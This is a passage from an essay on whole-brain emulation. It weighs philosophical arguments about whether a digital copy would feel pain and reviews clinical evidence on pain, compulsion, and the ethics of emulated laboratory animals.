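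Chalmers at first found this even harder to believe than fading. According to *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (Mogensen, 2025), he now thinks the fading argument is the stronger of the two. The switch argument can't rule out very slight differences in feeling. It also can't rule out differences that depend on speed, because a circuit running much faster than the brain around it couldn't replace a neural circuit. An emulation might well run faster or slower than a brain, although Chalmers sees no reason why speed alone should change an experience.

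### Could a chip do a neuron's job?

Step 2 assumes a great deal about the chips, and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, doubts that any chip could meet the requirement. In one example, which he takes from the philosopher Rosa Cao, a chip would have to detect nitric oxide at an enormous number of places, because this signalling molecule passes freely through cell membranes. Another example is that some spikes seem to protect a neuron from damaging by-products of its own metabolism. A chip has no such by-products, so its designers would have to model a neuron's metabolism to make the chip fire at the right times.

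Chalmers replies that his conclusion is conditional. If no chip can do what a neuron does, then a silicon brain with the same organisation cannot exist, and the question of what it would feel does not arise. This reply protects the argument but limits its use, because if a copy left out nitric oxide and behaved differently as a result, the argument could not show that it felt pain.

The chips probably don't have to be perfect. If their errors were smaller than the brain's own noise, the chess player would keep complaining about her back at every stage. Anyone who denied that the final version felt pain would still have to explain when the pain stopped and why she never mentioned the change.

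### Could she be wrong about her own pain?

People can be badly wrong about their experiences. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients no longer reason normally, whereas the half-replaced chess player does. Ned Block, who defends the biological theory of consciousness, objected in 2023 that the process by which she inspects her own experience has gone wrong too. As Mogensen reports, Block thinks Chalmers assumes his conclusion if he counts her as healthy merely because all her parts interact as they did before.

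The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, asks whom the argument could persuade. It is aimed at people who doubt that the silicon version feels pain, and who therefore already refuse to take its complaints at face value. They have no obvious reason to trust the same complaints from a woman halfway through the replacement. They could extend to her either their trust in the original woman or their distrust of the silicon version.

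Schwitzgebel also explains how the mistake could happen. Suppose that chips have replaced the part of her brain that produces pain, but the part that judges what she feels is still made of living neurons. The judging part receives the same signals it would receive if she were in pain, so it concludes that she is. In the same way, a person with perfect eyesight will call a red tree green if a device in front of the tree turns the red light green. In the earlier *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), Schwitzgebel made a similar point about the switch.

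Schwitzgebel's objection applies to pain as well as colour. The argument may seem stronger for pain, because many people think nobody can be wrong about being in severe pain. But even if people who inspect their own pain are never wrong about it, a doubter can say that the half-replaced woman no longer inspects anything and only talks as if she does.

Functionalists can also argue that if pain could vanish while everything the brain did stayed the same, it might seem to be luck that people complain of pain when they are in it. A biological theorist can answer that human pain is a certain kind of activity in living neurons, and that this activity causes the complaints. On this view, chips would cause the same complaints in a different way, without the pain.

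These replies make it possible to reject step 5, but the resulting view is complicated, because one kind of material would support both pain and talk of pain, while another would support only the talk. Schwitzgebel leans towards Chalmers's conclusion for a different reason. He thinks the universe probably contains many intelligent species with very different biology, and that humans would be strangely lucky to be among the few with the right material for consciousness.

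### Neither severe nor mild

Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, tries to avoid the choice in step 3 between a sudden stop and a gradual fade. He imagines admirers replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, a speck at a time. Partway through, there is no clear answer to whether the statue is bronze, but it remains a statue of Aristotle throughout.

If pain is a pattern of activity in a living brain, something similar could happen to the chess player. Partway through the operation, it would be unclear whether she still had a brain, and so whether she was in severe pain. But she would never mistake a mild pain for a severe one, so there would be no stage at which she was both clearly conscious and clearly wrong about her pain.

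This requires consciousness to have borderline cases, which many philosophers deny. Mogensen also assumes that each experience is conscious only as part of a single pattern across the brain. Otherwise, if the surgeons first replaced only the neurons that produce her pain, the pain should be gone, and a mostly living woman would be wrong about whether she was in pain.

Chalmers accepts a version of that assumption, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to it. Philosophers who reject it often do so because they think a small area of cortex can produce an experience by itself, even if the person can't report it. But if they are right, people might often be wrong about what they feel, which weakens step 5. Mogensen has found a real weakness, although his solution has the odd consequence that, for part of the operation, there would be no fact about whether the woman was suffering.

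### From replacement to scan-and-copy

Most proposals for emulation involve scanning a dead brain and building the whole copy at once, so no patient stays awake through the change. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), Chalmers argues that the route makes no difference to whether the copy is conscious. If experience depends only on how a system's parts affect one another, then a copy made from a scan has the same experiences as one made by gradual replacement, provided that the organisation is the same. (He is unsure whether the copy would also be the same person, which is a separate question.)

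But an emulation may well run on different hardware. In the replacement case, each chip sits where a neuron sat and sends signals to its neighbours. An ordinary computer stores numbers that represent the neurons, and its processors update them in turn. Chalmers anticipated this difference in his 1995 paper, where he imagined replacing each neuron with a tiny person who did its job, then gradually reducing the number of people until one did all the work and kept written records of every neuron's state. He thought the experience would survive, and would belong to the whole system and not to the person keeping the records.

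Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, conflicts with this last step. According to the theory, the amount of experience in a system depends on a quantity called Φ (phi), which roughly measures how much the system as a whole constrains its own past and future states beyond what its parts do separately. Φ depends on the physical connections between parts and has little to do with the program a computer runs. In 2015 Tononi and Christof Koch argued that an ordinary computer running a perfect simulation of a human brain would have almost no experience, because each of its transistors interacts directly with only a few others.

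Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues later took a system of four units with a fairly high Φ and designed a simple computer that reproduced everything it did. By the theory's measure, the computer broke up into many small pieces, each with a very low Φ, rather than forming one integrated whole.

Chips with the same physical connections as neurons might keep a high Φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness. The theory could therefore allow a chess player with a silicon brain to be in agony while her scanned copy, running the same model on ordinary hardware, felt almost nothing. If so, the people who chose the hardware would also be choosing whether the copy suffered.

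A functionalist can reply by rerunning Chalmers's argument, starting from the silicon brain. Engineers merge two chips into one processor that does both jobs, then add a third, and so on, while the patient keeps reporting severe pain. Supporters of the theory have to say that her pain fades without her noticing. They can defend this with the objections to step 5, so the reply is no stronger than the original argument.

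In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that by the theory's formula, a simple grid of logic gates that does nothing intelligent could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Aaronson thought this refuted the theory, but Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

### Simulated storms

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. He wrote that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave people drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulated mind to be a real one. He also imagined a man operating a vast set of water pipes, with a valve for every synapse in the brain of someone who speaks Chinese. The pipes would produce the right answers to questions in Chinese, but Searle thought that neither the man nor the pipes would understand a word, because the pipes would copy the pattern of the brain's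 activity without its power to produce mental states.

In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers replies that some properties survive simulation, since a simulated computer really is a computer. The example of a simulated rainstorm, which isn't wet, therefore doesn't rule out pain in a simulated brain until someone shows that pain is more like wetness than like computing. A hundred billion neurons do produce pain, although it is just as hard to see how they could as it is to see how the pipes could.

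In a 1992 passage that Chalmers quotes, Searle imagined a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with chips. The patient finds that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly describe a red object. If the same thing happened to the chess player, she would notice with relief that her back had stopped hurting and then hear herself go on complaining about it.

Chalmers points out that her relief would be a new thought, and something in her brain would have to produce it. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, and Searle presumably doesn't believe the chips feel relief. This objection seems decisive against Searle's version, unless thoughts can change with no change in what the brain does. It doesn't affect the simpler possibility that her pain disappears and she never finds out.

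### Life, mechanisms and scale

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. One of his arguments is that software can run on different machines because computers constantly correct small errors, which takes power. Brains use very little power, so they probably don't work this way, and whatever they compute may be inseparable from the tissue that computes it. Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, similarly tries to ground experience in how organisms keep themselves alive. This may seem especially plausible for pain, since one of its functions is to protect a living body.

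Functionalists can accept much of this biology. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* points out that a simulated process can differ physically from a biological one and still do a similar job, so the difference alone doesn't show that biology is necessary. Seth's point about energy is a good reason to expect brains to be hard to copy, but a weaker reason to think a successful copy would feel nothing. Seth says his objections make functionalism less plausible but don't disprove it.

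Block's position is slightly different. In his 2025 paper *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, he distinguishes a role, a pattern of what causes what, from a realizer, the thing that does the causing. An abacus and a calculator can both play the role of adding, but they have different realizers. Block thinks consciousness may need a particular kind of realizer. In a January 2026 interview on the podcast Mindscape, he said he cares more about the mechanism than the material, so neurons that worked the same way but used different ions might support consciousness just as well.

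Feeling may depend on the way brains turn chemical signals into electrical ones and back again. Block suggests, in what he calls a speculation, that purely electrical nervous systems did poorly in evolution. He mentions comb jellies, which seem to have had something close to such a system for at least part of their lives and did not give rise to more complex animals. Even if he is right about the jellies, chemical signals presumably helped animals by improving what their nervous systems could do, and an accurate emulation would reproduce that improvement. The example doesn't show that chemistry is also needed for feeling.

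A functionalist can also ask whether Block's realizers are themselves computing. If they are, modellers could emulate them too, at a finer level of detail. According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a SelfAwarePatterns blog post about the paper, Block accepts that people can argue about this but thinks the explanation must eventually reach something that isn't computation. He told Mindscape that a computer can carry out all the computations that describe freezing without anything turning solid.

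Chalmers also replies to such views by pointing out that the molecules in a living brain change all the time. If experience depended on such details, people's experiences might be changing constantly without their noticing. This is a problem for anyone who ties pain to particular molecules, but not for Block, because the mechanisms he has in mind stay the same as the molecules are replaced.

In Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru describe the brain's computation as a mixture of discrete events and continuous change, shaped at every level by the need to save energy. They call it "scale-inseparable", meaning that the algorithm can't be cleanly separated from the physical material that carries it out. They don't limit consciousness to carbon-based life, but they think a conscious machine may need hardware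 that computes as brains do.

This claim directly challenges scale separation, the condition that makes emulation practical, but it can be read in two ways. It might mean that no coarser model can predict what a brain does. In that case practical emulations will fail, and the failure should show in their behaviour. Seth mentions recent methods for measuring how much the fine details of a system improve predictions at a larger scale, so researchers may be able to test the claim directly. The fly brain model is some evidence against an extreme version, because it left out metabolism and still predicted most of the feeding responses its makers tested, though those reflexes are very different from human pain.

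The claim might instead mean that a coarser model could predict everything a person says and does but would still leave out what she feels. Only this reading gives a reason to doubt that a copy that behaves just as she does would have her feelings. To establish it, Milinkovic and Aru would need to show not only that the brain's scales affect one another but also that experience depends on details that make no difference to behaviour.

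SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) relies on the same idea as Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard. It compares a digital brain to digital music, which can lose a little of the original sound without harm. This is a good answer for behaviour, but applying it to pain requires assuming that feelings tolerate the same errors that behaviour does.

### What the copy's word is worth

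Suppose engineers have made an accurate copy of the chess player, with a simulated back that sends the same signals as her real one. The copy says its back hurts. It might suffer as she does, feel nothing, or feel something different, such as an itch, a faint ache or a pain worse than hers.

We can't tell from the copy's complaint which of these is true. In the notation used for the fly, let C now be the hypothesis that the copy suffers and B its statement that it hurts. P(B | C) and P(B | not C) are both close to 1, because the engineers built the copy to say what she would say, and she would say that it hurts. Further questions don't help, since the copy will also describe the pain and remember last night's as she would, and pay as much for relief.

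Carroll, the physicist who hosts Mindscape, objected to the rainstorm example by saying that an accurately simulated person in a simulated storm would report getting wet. That is true, but the person would report it whether or not he felt anything.

The switch experiment has the same problem. Chalmers predicts that if somebody installed the backup circuit in his head, he would report no change and become even more convinced that he was right. But he would report no change even if his experience had been switching back and forth. Restoring the neurons afterwards would not help either, because the patient's memories would match what she had said at the time.

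Block has suggested a better test for language models, which learn to talk about feelings from human writing. If developers removed all first-person writing from a model's training data and it still described a point of view of its own, he would find that much more convincing than anything current models say. The test wouldn't work on a copied brain, which contains a lifetime of talk about feelings. Even a copy of a newborn's brain, if accurate, would learn to say whatever the child would have.

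A copy's reports would still help engineers check and study the model. If the copy complained about its knee when the original complained about her back, the engineers would know they had made a mistake. If a change to the model stopped the complaints, they would know they had altered something involved in producing them. But they could interpret this as relief only if they already believed the copy had been in pain.

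The possibility that the copy feels something different is particularly hard to test, because the copy would inherit the word "burning" along with the original's other memories and would use it for whatever sensation it now had in the same circumstances. Chalmers's switch argument is the main reason to reject this possibility, and it assumes that people notice large changes in what they feel.

People may not wait for proof. Chalmers expects that once people have friends and relatives who behave normally with partly artificial brains, few will seriously doubt that these friends and relatives are conscious. He is probably right about how people would react, but they would react the same way even if their friends and relatives were not conscious.

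Studies of living people can show which kinds of brain activity go with pain, because nearly everyone accepts that other people's reports of pain are usually true. But in living people, the organisation that functionalists care about always occurs together with the biological mechanisms that Block cares about, so these studies can't show which produces the pain. Block told Mindscape that he sees no reason to favour either and gives each a 50 percent probability. Replacing neurons with chips would preserve the organisation without the biological mechanisms, but the patient would say the same thing whichever view was right.

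## Pain without distress and drives changed by drugs: can suffering and compulsion be left out?

Strokes, operations, drugs and rare genes have all, to some degree, removed suffering or a compulsion while leaving the rest of a person's mind intact. These cases are the best available guide to what might happen if engineers left the chess player's back pain or her gambling out of her copy, though they cannot settle whether a silicon brain would feel anything.

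### Pain that people don't mind

In 1928 Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described a woman who could tell sharp from dull all over her body but hardly reacted when they pricked her, pinched her or hit her with hard objects. She never pulled her arm away with any force or tried to avoid the painful stimuli. They named the condition asymbolia for pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* puts the number of reported cases at about 30.

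The best-known group is six stroke patients whom Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described in 1988. They recognised painful stimuli as painful but did not withdraw from them. According to *Pain suffering and the self*, they also failed to react to threatening gestures, five of them ignored verbal threats, and they seemed unable to learn to protect themselves. Their failure to react to threats means they had lost some of their sense of danger as well as the unpleasantness of pain.

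The neurologist Norman Geschwind suggested that damage to the insula, a region folded into the side of the brain, disconnects the areas that register a painful touch from those that produce the emotional response. The evidence is mixed. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* notes that the damage in Berthier's patients often spread beyond the insula, that no later study has repeated the finding, and that some people with insula damage become more sensitive to pain. The patient in that report had extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala on both sides, yet remained emotionally aware of pain. The brain may adapt after such damage, but the case makes it hard to identify any one region as the source of the distress.

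Surgeons sometimes try to reduce the distress on purpose. In a cingulotomy, they use a heated electrode to destroy a little tissue in the anterior cingulate, a region near the midline of the brain that contributes to emotion and attention. Patients with severe chronic pain often report afterwards that they still have the pain but it doesn't worry them. Kollenburg, Arnts and colleagues (2024), in *The cingulum*, reviewed 24 studies of the operation. They counted a patient as a responder if pain scores or painkiller use fell by at least 30 percent, or if the original study rated the relief as good.

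By that standard, 59 percent of 152 patients had responded within three months, 49 percent of 88 between three and six months, and 77 percent of 129 after a year or more. The last figure probably doesn't mean that the relief grows with time, because many of the patients in each period came from different studies, and in several studies the benefit faded. Most of the studies were small and had no sham operation for comparison.

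The operation can have other effects too. Among 420 patients, at least 29 had what their doctors called a change in affect, at least 20 were briefly confused, and 13 had seizures. The neuropsychologist Ronald Cohen and his colleagues found that patients started fewer actions of their own accord afterwards. One theory is that the operation works by making patients less able to fix their attention on the pain. If so, it might reduce the chess player's concentration as well as her pain.

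Surgeons can also implant electrodes in the same region to stimulate it. In the studies that Kollenburg and colleagues reviewed, 10 of 17 patients had responded within six months and 8 of 14 after at least a year, and these patients also called their pain "less bothersome". Doctors can turn the current off, so stimulation is a closer parallel to an adjustable setting in a copy. But 4 of 47 patients had seizures, and two of them developed epilepsy that drugs did not control.

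Both treatments suggest that distress can shrink while the sensation remains. Neither has removed the distress reliably or completely.

### Born without pain

Some people never feel pain from injuries. The gene SCN9A encodes a sodium channel that the body's pain-sensing nerves need, and people who inherit two faulty copies do not feel normal pain. *Functional confirmation that the R1488\* variant in SCN9A results in complete loss-of-function* reports more than 30 known mutations with this effect. These people usually have normal touch, reflexes and sense of limb position, but many cannot smell. Other mutations in the same gene cause extreme pain.

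Children born unable to feel pain can be seriously injured early in life. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three girls from one Bedouin family, aged 15, 5 and 3, who had burns, broken bones and missing toes. They had bitten off the tips of their tongues and pulled out their own teeth. One girl's broken shoulder was discovered only because it swelled. In *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region*, a boy scalded his face and body at 15 months without apparent pain and later fractured his skull several times by knocking his head.

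The girls could feel a light touch and a pinprick, so some information from their skin still reached their brains, but it wasn't enough to make them careful.

These cases reveal little about how the brain produces suffering, because the fault is mainly in nerves outside it. The brain can also produce pain without normal signals from those nerves. *Case Report* describes a 37-year-old woman with the condition who had never felt ordinary pain. After giving birth, she developed symptoms that she readily calls pain and that resemble pain from nerve damage.

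### A woman with little pain or anxiety

A Scottish woman came to doctors' attention at 66, when she needed almost no pain relief after a normally painful operation on her thumb. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019), in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, describe a lifetime of painless cuts, burns and dental work. She often noticed a burn only when she smelled it. Very hot chillies gave her a "pleasant glow" in the mouth.

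Unlike the people with SCN9A mutations, she also had unusually little anxiety. She scored 0 out of 21 on an anxiety questionnaire and 0 on a depression questionnaire, and she reported that she never panicked, even in a recent car accident. Her doctors found her talkative, happy and optimistic. She often forgot words mid-sentence and where she had put her keys.

She has two genetic changes that reduce the activity of FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide. This signalling molecule acts on the same receptors as cannabis. One change is a common variant of the FAAH gene, and the other is a missing stretch of DNA in a neighbouring gene called FAAH-OUT. Her blood contained 70 percent more anandamide than that of four comparison subjects, and about three times as much of two related molecules. Her son has the missing stretch but not the common variant, and he reports a milder insensitivity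 to pain.

She is the best evidence that a person can feel little pain or anxiety and still live an ordinary life. She married, raised two children and reached her sixties before anyone diagnosed the condition. But she is one person, and her cheerfulness could have other causes. Painlessness also did her some harm, since the arthritis in her hip had become severe without hurting. And she has felt this way since birth, which may be very different from losing pain and anxiety in middle age.

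Drug companies have tried to produce part of the effect in other people by blocking FAAH. Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity*, note that none of these drugs has reached the clinic after some 20 years of work. One killed a trial participant, apparently by acting on targets other than FAAH. When the team cut the same stretch of DNA out of human cells, the FAAH gene's activity fell by about half. In the woman's own skin cells, a network of other genes also behaved abnormally. An engineer who turned down only FAAH in a copy might therefore get a result as disappointing as the drugs'.

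### Urges from a pill

Parkinson's disease destroys neurons that release dopamine. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine at its receptors, and some patients who take them develop an irresistible urge to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. Binck, Pauly and colleagues found in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder* (2020) that 15.4 percent of 253 patients in Luxembourg taking these drugs showed signs of an impulse control disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of 217 patients not taking them.

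*Neuropsychiatric Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* names the DOMINION study as the main source on how common these disorders are. Among its 3,090 North American patients, 17.1 percent of those taking the drugs had such a disorder, compared with 6.9 percent of those not taking them, and 5 percent of all the patients had a gambling problem. A European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, reported that about 45 percent of patients had at least one such behaviour, using a broad list that included binge eating and excessive hobbies. Its figure for gambling, 4.2 percent, is close to DOMINION's.

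Most people who take the drugs never develop these disorders. Their effects range from mild changes that patients may welcome to bankruptcy, divorce and prosecution, according to *Parkinson's Disease*. People who take dopamine agonists for other illnesses are also at risk, so Parkinson's disease is not the only cause. The urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose, although withdrawal can cause anxiety and depression.

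So a drug can give someone a compulsion without first changing his values. A man who never cared for casinos can take such a drug, gamble away his savings, and be appalled at himself.

Lowering dopamine would not necessarily cure a gambler. In 2007 Martin Zack and Constantine Poulos gave people with a gambling disorder haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor. After playing a slot machine, they wanted to gamble more if they had taken haloperidol than if they had taken a placebo. The chess player's gambling developed without any drug. Years of betting have probably changed her synapses, and correcting her dopamine level would not undo that.

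### Taking a compulsion away

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may wash or check things for hours while knowing it is pointless. In 2020 Damiaan Denys and colleagues reported on 70 patients whom other treatments had failed. Surgeons implanted electrodes near the nucleus accumbens, a region important for reward and motivation. After a year of stimulation, symptom scores had fallen by 40 percent on average. Thirty-six patients responded well, 12 responded partly and 22 did not respond. In an earlier blinded comparison of 14 patients, scores were about 25 percent lower with the current on than off, so expectation does not explain all of the benefit.

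The stimulation also made some patients temporarily overexcited or impulsive. One man treated by the same group developed a harmless but unintended passion for the music of Johnny Cash, which disappeared when the stimulator's battery ran down.

The most complete escapes from a compulsion have followed accidental brain damage. Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues (2022), in *Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit*, studied 129 people who were smoking every day when a stroke or other injury damaged part of their brain. Sixty-nine (53 percent) kept smoking, while 34 (26 percent) quit within a day, found it easy, never relapsed and reported no craving. The other 26 quit without meeting all of those conditions.

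A stroke gives a smoker good reasons to quit, but fear does not usually remove the craving. Among the 57 patients who took further tests, those who had lost the addiction did about as well as the continuing smokers on intelligence, memory and mood. This suggests an addiction can end without much damage to the rest of the mind, although the tests may have missed subtler losses. The data are also retrospective and depend on patients' own reports.

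The location of the damage matters most to anyone hoping to remove an addiction from a copy. Joutsa and colleagues found that the injuries that ended the addiction were in many different places, and no single spot explained the result. They therefore used brain scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active together with each damaged spot. The injuries that ended the addiction tended to share a pattern of connections, which the team interpreted as a circuit for addiction.

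That interpretation is now in dispute. In its basic form, the method works as follows. Let C be a table in which C(i, j) measures how closely activity in regions i and j is linked in healthy people. If S patients have damage in regions i₁ to i_S, the map's value at region j is

(1/S) × [C(i₁, j) + C(i₂, j) + … + C(i_S, j)]

When the damage is scattered widely, this sum approaches the average link between region j and the whole brain, which is unrelated to any particular symptom. In *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) tried the method on the injuries that had ended addiction and on 100 injuries with mixed symptoms. The two maps had a correlation of 0.93. Even 100 artificial injuries gave a correlation of 0.71.

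Joutsa and colleagues compared the patients who lost the addiction with those who kept smoking, which should remove some of this shared pattern. But van den Heuvel and colleagues argue that such comparisons still only reweight the same table. Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, who use the method, reply that they test whether each map is specific to its condition. In the 2022 study's test of this kind, the addiction map resembled a map for alcoholism risk more than chance would predict, and did not match the maps for 37 other measures. František Váša of King's College London says in *'Overdue' debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026) that the truth probably lies between the two sides.

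The 34 recoveries are real whichever side is right, but it is less certain that anyone knows which circuit to remove. *Rewiring reward in addiction* (Levin-Carrion, Riestra and colleagues, 2026) describes mixed results from deliberate attempts to treat addiction. In the only randomised trial of stimulating the nucleus accumbens for alcoholism, 12 patients increased their abstinence from 28 to 74 percent of days after 18 months, but the stimulation did not delay their first drink during the blinded phase. In alcohol-dependent rats, stimulating the same region increased drinking after a period of abstinence.

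Surgeons in China have destroyed tissue in the nucleus accumbens to treat heroin addiction. In one series, 42 of 78 patients were still abstinent after four years, and 18 of 74 had psychological side effects, most of them temporary. Another group reported changes in appetite, weight and sex drive. A gentler method directs ultrasound at the region from outside the skull. *Translational prospectives for deep brain stimulation and low-intensity focused ultrasound neuromodulation* reports that it reduced opioid cravings by about 90 percent and that 5 of 8 patients were abstinent after 90 days. No trial has yet compared it with a sham treatment.

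### Leaving things out of a copy

None of these researchers was writing about emulation, so applying any of their findings in patients to a copy is an inference. The starting point is a faithful copy, which includes the circuits behind pain and craving.

The simplest way to spare a copy pain would be to leave out the signals from its simulated body, which engineers could do without understanding the brain. The copy would then resemble a person with an SCN9A mutation. Its simulated body also need not burn or break. But neither measure would stop pain that the brain produces by itself, as the chess player's brain may after years of back trouble. Missing signals may even cause pain, as they seem to in many amputees who feel pain in the lost limb.

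Engineers could also imitate surgery by deleting from the model the tissue that a surgeon would destroy in a cingulotomy, and they could restore it if the result was bad. This too requires only the knowledge that surgeons already have, and it would probably bring the same partial relief and some of the same side effects. Removing only the distress is much harder and would require the kind of reverse engineering that Byrnes thinks emulation needs anyway.

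An accidental omission is more worrying, because nobody would have chosen what went missing. A copy with parts missing would not necessarily suffer less. *Pain Perception and Modulation* reports that strokes in the thalamus, which relays signals from the body, often cause lasting pain. Many of the brain's connections suppress activity, so a scan that missed some of them could leave a copy in pain that the original never had.

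Giving a copy too much dopamine could be as harmful as giving it too little. Too much might turn a cautious person into a gambler, as it does in some Parkinson's patients. In the 1990s, Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter bred mice that could not make dopamine. The mice could swallow, but they stopped feeding themselves and starved within weeks unless they received a drug that replaced the dopamine. A copy in that state would have no compulsions, but it would also have no interest in chess or in its daughter.

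### Ten molecules per synapse

The drug LSD shows how little chemistry it can take to transform experience. A typical dose is 100 micrograms. Suppose that one percent of it, or one microgram, is in the brain at the peak of the effect. (This is a reasonable guess. The drug's concentration in blood plasma peaks at about 1.3 nanograms per millilitre after such a dose, and a brain of 1.4 litres at that concentration would hold nearly two micrograms.) One mole of LSD weighs 323 grams, so the number of molecules is

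(10⁻⁶ ÷ 323) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 1.9 × 10¹⁵

If the brain has 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, that is an average of about nine molecules per synapse. Estimates of the number of synapses range from about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so the average could be between two and nineteen. These averages divide all the molecules among the synapses, although most of the molecules are elsewhere.

These few molecules can make walls seem to breathe and make a person feel that she is no longer separate from the world, though she will still know her daughter's name. The same dose may cause joy on one occasion and terror on another.

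It would be easy to conclude that a model must track every molecule, but the calculation does not show that. One microgram in 1.4 litres is about 2.2 nanomoles per litre. LSD binds to its main target, a type of serotonin receptor, so tightly that roughly 1 to 4 nanomoles per litre is enough to occupy half of the receptors. If c is the concentration and K is the concentration that occupies half, the share occupied is

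c / (c + K)

With these figures, the share is between a third and two thirds, though it is probably lower because some of the drug sticks to other things. Even so, a tiny quantity of LSD has a large effect on this receptor, in the same direction all over the brain. A drug that blocks the receptor prevents most of the experience.

The danger for a copy is therefore an error in a sensitive component that is repeated throughout the brain, like the systematic errors that add up across a neuron's inputs. If modellers set the resting activity of this one receptor too high, the copy might live in something like a permanent LSD trip, with its memories and skills largely intact. Engineers could catch such a mistake by comparing the model with living tissue, because LSD also changes how small pieces of brain tissue behave in a dish, but they could not run that test for a receptor they did not know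 about.

### Well-being without suffering

The philosopher David Pearce thinks people should want to remove suffering even where it evolved because it was useful. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), he proposed using biotechnology to abolish it in all sentient life. He wants people to experience "gradients" of well-being, so that a bad event would feel less wonderful than a good one but never actually bad. If everyone were equally happy all the time, they would have no reason to prefer one thing to another. Pearce doubts that a digital computer could have unified experiences at all, so he would reject extending his proposal to a digital copy of a brain.

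A standard model of learning supports part of his idea. Let r be the reward at each moment and V the total reward that a learner expects from then on, with each later step counting for a fraction γ of the one before. The learner adjusts its behaviour according to its surprise:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Now add a constant k to every reward, so that even the worst one is above zero. Every V rises by k/(1 − γ), and the change in δ is

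k + γk/(1 − γ) − k/(1 − γ) = 0

The learner's prediction errors stay the same, so it learns exactly what it would have learned before. In this model, learning requires some outcomes to be better than others, but none has to be below zero.

However, feelings may follow δ, the difference between the actual and expected reward, more closely than r, the reward itself. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people to rate their happiness during a gambling game, first in a laboratory and then through a phone app with more than 18,000 players. Happiness depended less on how much people had won than on whether they had done better than they expected. If suffering works the same way, raising every reward would leave disappointment as painful as ever. Pain may also be more than a low value on a scale of pleasure, since it has its own nerves and reflexes and takes over a person's attention. Pearce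 needs a signal that changes behaviour as effectively as pain does but doesn't hurt, and nobody has shown that such a signal is possible.

The surgeon Paul Brand tried to build a substitute for pain for people who had lost feeling to leprosy. His team connected pressure sensors in gloves and shoes to a buzzer or a light, but patients ignored the warnings when they were busy. The team then replaced the buzzer with an electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling, and patients switched it off when they wanted to do something that would trigger it. Engineers could give a copy an alarm it could not switch off, or a reflex that made it let go of a hot pan. The reflex would protect its hand, but the copy would also need some reason not to pick up the pan again.

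Critics of a painless life also worry about sympathy. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people born unable to feel pain. They recognised pain in faces as well as other people did. But when they watched videos of accidents that did not show the victim's reaction, they rated the pain lower than other people did and felt less disturbed. Among the 12, those with more emotional empathy gave higher ratings. So people can understand others' pain without having felt it, but they may need more visible cues and more empathy to do so. A copy of an adult would have an advantage over these 12 people because it would remember what pain was like.

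The chess player's back pain is the strongest candidate for leaving out. It comes from an old injury and warns her of nothing new, and a copy with a healthy simulated back would have even less use for it. Acute pain is harder to give up, though it would be less necessary in a safe simulated world.

The case is weakest for dissatisfaction. The chess player wants to stop gambling partly because she feels bad about it the next morning. If engineers removed that feeling and left the urge, her copy might go on betting every night and see no reason to quit. A questionnaire would record that it was happier than the original, and its losses at the betting site would probably grow. Engineers could avoid this by removing the urge first, but they know even less about how to do that than about how to relieve pain. (Whether the chess player could authorise either change on the copy's behalf is a separate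 matter.)

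## The emulated laboratory animal: how to treat a copy that might suffer

A mouse cannot consent to an experiment, on itself or on a copy, so people decide how much pain a researcher may cause it. To test a new painkiller, researchers commonly inject an irritant into a mouse's hind paw, heat the paw and time how quickly the mouse pulls it away, with and without the drug. A laboratory with an accurate emulation of a mouse could do this in software. It would make the nerves of the simulated paw fire as they do after the injection, add the drug's effects to the model and time the same movement. The copy might feel pain during the test, even though no living animal would.

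### Assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed the principle of assuming the most. Researchers should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*) and treat it accordingly. They would give an emulated mouse or fly the care they should give a real one.

The principle sets a default that evidence can overturn, and people can follow it without believing that the copy suffers. Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* reports Sandberg's example of such evidence. If the electrical activity inside the model looked nothing like the real animal's, the copy would probably be too inaccurate to share the animal's experiences.

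Sandberg argues that researchers should protect an emulated animal in case it can suffer, because theories of consciousness disagree about whether software can feel anything. He would rather they waste some time and money protecting a copy that feels nothing than torture one that feels pain, possibly thousands of times, since they can run the same program repeatedly.

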